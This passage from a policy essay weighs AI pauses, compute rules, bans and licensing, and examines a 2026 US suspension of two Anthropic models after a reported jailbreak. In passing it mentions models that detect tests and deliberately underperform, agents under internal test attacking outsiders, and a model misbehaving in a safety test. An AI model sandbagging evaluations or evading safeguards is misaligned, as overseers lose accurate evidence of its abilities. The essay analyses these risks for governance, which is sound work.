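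### Pausing on a condition, and banning superintelligence

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a conditional pause. Developers would continue until a model showed an agreed sign of danger, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and then stop until they could deal with it. A conditional pause meets the necessity test better than an immediate one because it burdens developers only once the danger appears. It also addresses part of Belrose's case, since safety researchers could study the most capable harmless models in the meantime.

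This approach then depends on how reliable the sign is. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability would not set off a trigger based on measuring that ability. Companies would also dispute borderline results when a pause could cost them billions. Governments could reduce these problems by choosing several signs, including real incidents, and setting each trigger well below the level they fear, although triggers set that low would sometimes stop a harmless model.

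The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above the upper limit and monitor the chips. People could keep using existing AI. The ban would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which might take decades.

Researchers could keep improving the algorithms despite the ban on training, so the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say the prohibited area is narrow but may grow. The research ban is the most restrictive part of any measure considered here, because it limits what people may investigate as well as what companies may build.

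Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft would also sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian rule, possibly expose secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They think the alternative is a race with at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and they note that governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

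They also explain why a less restrictive measure wouldn't work. A licensing authority can't certify a superintelligence as safe if nobody knows how to make one safe. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

Licensing could still work when the authority doesn't know how to certify a system, because the authority can refuse to certify it. If developers bear the burden of proof, a strict licence would block superintelligence while allowing anything that can pass. The main weakness of a national licence is that it can't bind a developer in another country. That is a reason for an international agreement, but the agreement could require licensing instead of a ban. A total ban becomes necessary only if inspectors would be fooled,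 or if governments would pressure them to approve a model they shouldn't.

### Six rules for slowing a frontier lab

Pauses and limits on computing power also come in different designs, and an economist at Texas A&M University has compared some of them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier lab from the point at which AI can take over its programming (capability *F* = 0) to the point at which AI outperforms the best human experts (*F* = 1). The lab divides its computing power *K* into a share *i* for customers, a share *x* for research that makes models more capable and a share *s* for safety research. With the numbers from Gan's main scenario, three equations describe each month:

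- Capability: d*F*/d*t* = *θ* × √(*xK*) × 10^*F*
- Safety knowledge: d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05))
- Danger: *λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

In the first equation, *θ* sets the overall speed. Quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the rate of progress, and research is ten times faster at the end than at the start because the lab's own models help with it. In the second equation, *σ* measures how productive safety research is. Half of the usual learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 100 per cent makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

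The third equation contains two kinds of danger. State hazard, *h*, is the danger of operating a model at a given capability level, and it builds up for as long as the lab stays there. Step hazard, *k*, comes from each increase in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. Every additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, *S*, halves both. If *H* is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−*H*).

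Gan takes the scenario's numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes them as judgements, not estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months. The lab gives half of it to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and the rest to customers. At that rate, safety research removes about 8.3 per cent of the danger each month.

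The six rules are:

- Compute floors reserve minimum shares for customers and safety, which cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent.
- A safety floor moves computing power from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone.
- A pause with safety stops capability research for 12 months and gives its share to safety.
- A customer pause stops both kinds of research for 12 months and gives everything to customers.
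- A research lag lets the lab use only an old model, 21 months old in the main scenario, to help with its research.
- A ceiling caps the danger per month, at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and the lab slows down as much as it must.

Gan assumes that a rival country is about a year behind, and so adjusts each rule to make the lab reach its most delayed milestone exactly 12 months late. The safety floor is the exception, because it generally causes no delay. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule reduces the probability of catastrophe under ten assumptions about safety research and the timing of the danger. A negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

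| Assumption | Compute floors | Safety floor | Pause with safety | Customer pause | Research lag | Ceiling | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 29.1 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 10.5 | Floors |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −12.1 | −24.5 | Pause with safety |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | 14.9 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −6.4 | −20.8 | Pause with safety |
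| 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 41.0 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 60.1 | Floors |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 63.2 | 35.9 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 18.9 | 65.0 | Ceiling |
| Half of safety knowledge becomes obsolete | 47.2 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | Floors |
| Safety research benefits from growing compute | 70.9 | 43.7 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 36.0 | 73.7 | Ceiling |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | −23.9 | Floors |
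| A quarter of the danger comes after the period | 60.3 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 19.8 | Floors |
| State hazard continues after the period | 64.3 | 32.9 | 55.5 | 11.8 | 29.8 | 52.3 | Floors |

Compute floors do best under six assumptions. A pause with safety does best when safety research is weak, and a ceiling does best when safety research becomes more productive as models or the supply of computing power grow. Only the floors and the pause with safety give large reductions under most of the assumptions.

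Both pauses stop capability research for a year, but in the main scenario the pause with safety takes off almost 55 points and the customer pause about 12. A law that only told companies to stop training larger models would allow either, and a company losing money would have a strong incentive to sell the freed computing power to customers. Anyone who defends a pause as time for safety research therefore needs a rule about how the company uses that time.

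The ceiling does badly in some rows because the delays it causes tend to come late, when the models are already dangerous. The research lag has the same problem. A late delay is worthwhile when safety research has become more productive by then, or when the danger continues after the period.

In a separate comparison, Gan leaves the ceiling at its original level. The lab then falls 25 months behind if safety research is half as productive and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Catastrophe becomes more likely than at full speed, because a small monthly danger adds up over so long a delay. That result partly reflects Gan's choice to start every case from the same 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. If the underlying danger stays the same and safety research is half as productive, the probability at full speed rises to 93.5 per cent, and the same ceiling lowers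 it to 88.1 per cent.

The timing of a pause matters too. Let *A* be the total danger still ahead, *m* the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. A short pause reduces the total danger if *mA* is greater than *w*. At the start of the scenario, *mA* is about 0.119 and *w* about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. With safety research at its usual share, a pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead.

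This is a problem for conditional pauses, which by design begin when something has gone wrong. The trigger has to go off early enough that the lab's model is still fairly safe during the pause. An early start isn't always best, though. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn on early models becomes obsolete, the best 12-month pause begins in the tenth month and takes off 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for one that begins immediately.

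If safety research achieves nothing, floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the research lag raises it by 16.8, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because chips accumulate during the pause and the lab then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Belrose treated this faster progress after a pause as a reason not to pause. The model gets the opposite result only because it assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if that assumption is wrong.

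A regulator might want to limit both danger and delay. In the main scenario, no rule can guarantee both limits unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is 69 per cent as productive, a lab could meet both by spending a year on safety research alone and then repeating its original development path with all spare computing power going to safety, but customers would get nothing for 30 months.

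The safety floor may be the most useful column for the necessity test. In the main scenario, this rule, the mildest of the six, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 29 percentage points without delaying any new models. Only customers are worse off, because services become slower or scarcer. But a 46 per cent chance of catastrophe would remain, so a government that wanted to halve the danger would need a stronger rule. Even compute floors would leave a chance of about 16 per cent, which few people would call acceptable. On these numbers, the floors fail Birch's adequacy test for anyone who wants a risk below, say, 1 per cent.

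The numbers are too speculative to base a policy on. The model assumes that the lab obeys, that officials can measure danger, that they can tell safety research from capability research, and that the rival's pace is fixed. The comparison between the rules is more credible than any single figure, and it mostly holds when Gan doubles the period to 36 months.

### Necessity in EU law

European regulators already have to apply a legal version of these tests, because EU law requires every EU measure to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to model evaluation, a fairly modest burden. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has obliged developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and regulators must decide how much evaluation they may demand.

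The legal test has three parts. A measure must be suitable, which is close to being effective. It must be necessary, meaning that no equally effective measure is less restrictive. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Because of the word "clearly", the state can satisfy this last part more easily than the proportionality condition of Childress and colleagues, which requires the benefits to outweigh the burdens.

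Mougan and colleagues suggest that a suitable evaluation should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk in question, and scientifically rigorous. The burden of an evaluation includes money, staff and computing time, and how far outsiders intrude into the company's systems.

They work through the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compare three existing tests:

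- HonestCyberEval is cheap. It shows the model the code that contains the flaw, so failing it is informative but passing it proves little.
- BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes considerable effort to set up.
- CyberGym has the most varied and realistic set of flaws and gives the most reliable results. It also appears to be the most expensive.

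All three are necessary, because each reaches some level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach as cheaply. The necessity condition can rule out a wasteful test, but it can't determine whether to use a cheap, rough one or an expensive, accurate one. Allen and Selgelid found the same limit in the public health version. The regulator has to make that choice in the balancing step, and Mougan and colleagues accept that it requires a value judgement.

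They advise starting with the cheap test and moving to more demanding ones only if the result is worrying or unclear. They think a model that convincingly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. That is sensible if the model performs as well as it can, but less safe if it detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Regulators would therefore need to give some demanding tests at random, even to models that look harmless.

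The same reasoning applies at every level of restriction. A regulator can start by requiring disclosure from every large developer, then test the models that look dangerous and refuse to license those that fail. Each added restriction is then based on evidence about a particular model, unlike a general pause or a fixed cap on training.

### Which measures are necessary, and for what

An AI measure can be necessary only for a particular goal. The table lists six goals a government might state, with the mildest measure that seems likely to achieve each. The pairings are judgements based on the evidence above, and none of the bills or papers sets them out.

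| Stated goal | Mildest measure likely to achieve it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders know what risks developers are taking | Disclosure |
| No company releases a model that has failed a test for a serious danger | Testing with a power to refuse release, which amounts to licensing |
| Agents under internal test don't attack outsiders again | Safety standards and outside assessment for internal use |
| Governments can still slow AI development in a few years' time | A register of AI chips and monitoring of large data centres |
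| Safety researchers gain about a year | Compute floors, or a pause that moves computing power to safety, with the main rivals taking part |
| Nobody builds superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe | An international ban on large training runs, with limits on research |

Governments can defend the measures in the first four rows now. Most people would accept their goals, the incidents of July 2026 show that the danger is real, and in each case the next less restrictive measure would fail for an obvious reason. For example, disclosure doesn't stop a release, and a licence that applies only at release doesn't cover a test inside the company.

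The fifth row is harder to defend, because whether a year's delay reduces the danger depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the United States acted alone, it might have only half that time before a Chinese company caught up. Agreeing in advance on the conditions for a pause is much easier to justify, since the agreement imposes little burden unless the warning signs appear.

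A worldwide ban is probably necessary for the last goal, since one developer anywhere could undermine any weaker measure. But this goal allows almost no risk, so whoever adopts it has already chosen something close to a ban. Supporters would have to defend that choice to people who would accept some risk for new medicines, and then show that governments could keep up limits on research for decades. An international licensing system that refused only the models nobody could show to be safe would pursue nearly the same goal less restrictively, and supporters of the ban would first have to explain why licensing wouldn't work.

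## Who decides, for how long and at whose cost: the June 2026 model suspension

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had never before used export controls, the rules on what Americans may send abroad, to take an AI model away from the public. The order lasted 18 days and is probably the closest AI has come to the case of Harlan's passenger, because officials suspected a danger, restricted access to the models and lifted the restriction after an inspection.

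### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, so it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend software. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad before the suspension. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The paper also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on a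 list officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access at the government's request.

Then researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

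Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

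### The government's reasons

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The government's side comes from leaks, social media posts and one hearing in Congress. Officials did not all give the same reason for the suspension.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest account. He claimed that officials asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first insisted there was no real problem. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

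A second reason was that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It is unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic says they never raised the suspicion in their talks.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a third version to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that other departments had not reviewed it because the law didn't require them to.

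The differences matter because each reason calls for a different remedy. A better classifier addresses the jailbreak, but not a Chinese group's access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards anyway.

### The order and the tests

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before the facts were clear. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and a credible tester got past those safeguards within days of the launch. Even a small failure is evidence about how well the other safeguards work. On 12 June nobody could rule out that a technique that unlocked minor abilities would soon unlock major ones. A serious cyberattack can do irreversible damage, while Anthropic could switch the model back on. In Harlan's quarantine example, officials could hold a healthy passenger on evidence no stronger than this.

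The evidence of actual danger was thin, though. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government's reply, which an administration official gave to Axios, was that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. That argument is about what the model might do if someone found a wider jailbreak, which Amazon hadn't done.

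Kessler told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses such risks. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It also says that by 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. The public had been able to try for only three days, which weakens this evidence.

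Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's test the following month make the government's general unease look more reasonable. But they involved a model misbehaving with its safeguards off, rather than a criminal misusing one, and officials could not have known about them in June.

The order's effectiveness depends on which danger it was meant to reduce. It could do little about the abilities Amazon had demonstrated, since anyone could get them from GPT-5.5, or from a Chinese model that no American order can switch off. It did remove access to whatever only Mythos-class models could do. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That objection is sound for software people can copy, but both models ran on machines Anthropic could control, and they were offline within five hours.

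The order also took tools away from some defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that U.S. allies lost cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI lost access to the models while it was evaluating them.

Critics who doubt that the suspension was necessary can point out that a targeted fix existed within weeks. But it didn't exist on 12 June, and the government can fairly say that it asked for a voluntary fix first. However, Anthropic had only ninety minutes to answer that request, and milder orders were available. Lutnick could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or required Fable 5 to refuse all cybersecurity requests in the meantime. He could also have left Mythos 5 available, since the flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards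 and only vetted defenders could use Mythos 5. Suspending both models makes sense only if the real worry was who had access.

The order stopped businesses and researchers around the world from using a product they had started to rely on, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that American AI companies may also sell less abroad if their government can cut customers off overnight. These harms must be weighed against the unknown chance that somebody would have found a worse jailbreak and used it. A suspension of a few days, while outsiders checked how far the jailbreak went, seems proportionate, but eighteen days is much harder to defend on the public evidence.

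The order did worst on public justification. Lutnick sent it as a private letter, which became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national.

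In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. Childress and colleagues allow officials to withhold some information temporarily for national security reasons. That could justify withholding the details of the jailbreak, but hardly the conditions for ending the order.

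It is also unclear whether the law allowed the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

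### Nationality, and a plague quarantine in 1900

At the end of May 1900, San Francisco quarantined about twelve blocks of Chinatown because of suspected plague. Jew Ho, a grocer who lived there, complained that officials enforced the quarantine only against Chinese residents. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), the federal judge William Morrow agreed and struck down the quarantine. He also found that it made little medical sense, because confining more than 10,000 people together could spread the disease among them. He let the city keep isolating individual houses where it suspected infection.

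Lutnick's order has a similar flaw because it restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a hacking tool. On its face, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a British hospital. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the model could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

The comparison has limits. Chinese residents lost their freedom of movement because of their race, whereas foreign users lost access to a product. Export law exists to keep technology from foreign powers, so it has to distinguish in some way between Americans and others, and American courts give the government more latitude to do this in matters of national security. Anthropic also withdrew the models from everyone, so Americans lost access too.

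Lutnick partly abandoned the nationality rule, which is the better evidence against it. His letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for named organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Sorting by organisation is much closer to Morrow's idea of quarantining only suspect houses.

Morrow also said that, based on the testimony of the doctors who appeared for Jew Ho, he would have concluded there was no plague in the city. He was wrong, and plague killed more than a hundred people there over the next few years. A measure against a real danger can still be badly designed, so even if Fable 5 was dangerous, that would not by itself justify the nationality rule.

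### Time limits, appeals and compensation

Modern quarantine law gives people in Jew Ho's position more protection. During Toronto's SARS outbreak in 2003, health officials identified about 23,000 people who had been near a patient and asked them to stay at home for ten days after their last contact. Nearly all agreed, and officials needed a legal order for only 27. Anyone who received one could ask an independent board for a hearing within 15 days, though the order usually applied in the meantime. The Canadian government waived the waiting period for sickness benefits, and Ontario passed a law protecting the jobs of people in quarantine.

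| | Toronto quarantine, 2003 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Ten days after last contact | None; it lasted 18 days |
| Reasons | Public | Private letter |
| Appeal | Hearing before an independent board | Lawsuit in a federal court |
| Support | Job protection and quicker sickness benefits | No known scheme |

The quarantine limit was ten days because someone who stayed well that long was very unlikely to have SARS. No comparable waiting period can show that an AI model is safe, so the time limit on a suspension has to be based on how long an inspection takes. Suspensions could follow U.S. federal quarantine rules, which since 2017 have required officials to reassess an order against an individual within 72 hours. A similar rule would have let the government act just as fast on 12 June, but required it to reassess the suspension by 15 June and report its findings.

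The available appeal, a lawsuit, was of little use. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software depends on Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June. Legion, which has some Canadian developers working from Canada, described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. No court in that case decided whether the order was lawful, so the government can use the same power again with that question still open.

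### The power to stop a model, and to restart it

A government with no proper power to suspend a model will use whatever power it has. Perez found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain binding requirements on stopping. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system while it is operating. The others mostly provide for cutting off a service or someone's use of it. In the EU, the company using a high-risk system and the person overseeing it have the power to stop it while it is running, but no public authority does.

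None of the forty rules fully specifies when a system may start again. Perez thinks the June case was better in this respect than most of the rules, because the government restored access in stages, based on evidence. That assessment seems fair, but officials worked out the stages as they went along.

Somebody also has to be willing to use a legal power. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. In 340 of the 972 incidents in Perez's data in which nobody stopped a harmful AI system, somebody already had the means to stop it.

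The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create a specific power. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- It generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.
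- Those companies must be able to cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut it down completely.
- The Department of Homeland Security may order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.
- The response can range from throttling a model's abilities to limiting access, suspending it or shutting it down.
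- Ignoring an emergency shutdown order can cost up to $20 million a day.

The range of responses is the bill's best feature, because it lets officials satisfy the necessity and least infringement tests. In June, throttling Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities might have been enough. The threshold of catastrophic harm also restrains officials, and Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have met it. The revenue requirement leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's, because it exempts a company that has sold nothing yet.

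### Permission without a licence

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a voluntary testing scheme. Developers may let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The section creating the scheme says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

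The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It points out that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that the wider launch came after officials approved it in July. In August the administration reportedly finished the details of the scheme but did not publish them. Kessler's testimony supports the think tank's claim. When a congressman asked him what would make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

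After the June suspension, a developer that releases a powerful model without the government's approval risks having it suspended overnight. That practical effect is close to what the centre describes when it calls the suspension a stark contradiction of the executive order. The centre slightly overstates the contradiction, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and another section preserves the powers agencies already had.

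Licensing may well be justified for such models, but an unofficial licence has the burdens of a real one without published standards or a right of appeal. The order also expressly gives nobody enforceable rights. A company can't know whether officials turned it down because its model was dangerous or because they disliked its politics, and Anthropic had reason to wonder after the Pentagon dispute. The centre accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

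### Randomly chosen citizens

Birch would give part of the decision to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. Ireland is the usual example. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens there spent five weekends on abortion law and recommended a major change, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum.

An assembly couldn't have handled Amazon's report. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and an assembly held over five weekends would have taken longer than the whole suspension. Some of the evidence was also secret. But an assembly could decide in advance, for example, how long the government may withdraw a model on suspicion alone, or how much hacking ability the public will tolerate in a product that also helps people defend their computers.

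The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection. Assembly members often change their minds as they learn more, so by the end they no longer think like the public they came from, and she questions why everyone else should defer to them. Ireland answered this by putting the recommendation to a public vote. France held no such vote, and President Macron dropped or weakened many of the proposals from a 150-member climate convention after promising to pass them on unfiltered.

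Whoever organises an assembly also chooses its experts and frames its questions, which gives a government or company plenty of opportunity to steer the result. An American assembly also would not represent the Canadians, Britons and South Koreans whom the June order affected. But neither problem is a reason to prefer the method used in June, when a few officials set the acceptable level of risk in private. If an assembly gave advice, the public could at least compare the officials' decision with it.

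### How a restriction should end

Lutnick lifted the order on terms that went beyond the original problem. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for its future models. Health officials don't usually make a traveller's release from quarantine depend on promises about later trips. Lutnick also kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

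According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted during the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known technique can achieve this. A temporary suspension with an exit condition that nobody can meet is effectively a permanent ban.

An international pause would have the same problem on a larger scale. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early. Finke then rated possible conditions for relaxing a cap on the computing power used in training:

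| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, allowing a country to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
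| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Every condition for lifting the cap has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies can stockpile chips while they wait. People care most about progress in preparedness, but there is no agreed way to measure it. An incident count seems objective, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

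Finke therefore combines several of them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre.

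Under Finke's plan, the restriction ends if nobody agrees on anything. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue it, which answers Barnett's worry about temporary measures becoming permanent. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will find this reckless, since a deadlock would lift the cap even without any progress. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, by contrast, keeps the ban until superintelligence can be built safely. A shorter renewable term might be a reasonable compromise for a measure as burdensome as a pause, because governments would have to defend the pause repeatedly but one missed deadline wouldn't be decisive.

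### What a rich company is owed, and what its users are

Upshur's principle of reciprocity was meant for people who stay at home so that their neighbours don't fall ill. Anthropic had created the risk in question, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so few taxpayers would want to compensate it for 18 days of lost sales.

Reciprocity doesn't have to be financial. A company that switches off its best product at the government's request could reasonably expect a quick inspection, a written list of what it has to fix, and the same treatment for rivals whose models can do the same things. In June, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable 5 was offline.

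Regulators have a practical reason to be fair even to a rich company. Many governments pay farmers for animals they order slaughtered during an outbreak, partly so that farmers will report sick animals instead of hiding them. AI regulators need the same honesty. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned, in remarks that Nolan quotes, that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers may also hesitate before their next report, because this one led to the suspension of a product that Amazon had invested in and used.

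The users have a stronger claim. Legion had nothing to do with the jailbreak and could not have fixed it. For such businesses, reciprocity might mean some notice where the danger allows it, a working substitute, and refunds. The developer should pay if the inspection finds that it released a model it knew to be unsafe, and the government should pay if officials acted carelessly on a weak report. In cases between these, the money could come from a common fund that frontier developers pay into, since they all profit from models that may have to be withdrawn.

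Anthropic's foreign employees come closest to the people Upshur had in mind. Because of their citizenship, the order barred them from the models they worked on, though most had no part in the fault that prompted it. They probably kept their salaries, but under a longer order some could have lost their jobs, and with them the right to stay in the country. Ontario's 2003 law would be easy to adapt to this case. Employers could not dismiss anyone because of a suspension order, and the government could not count the lost work against an employee's visa.
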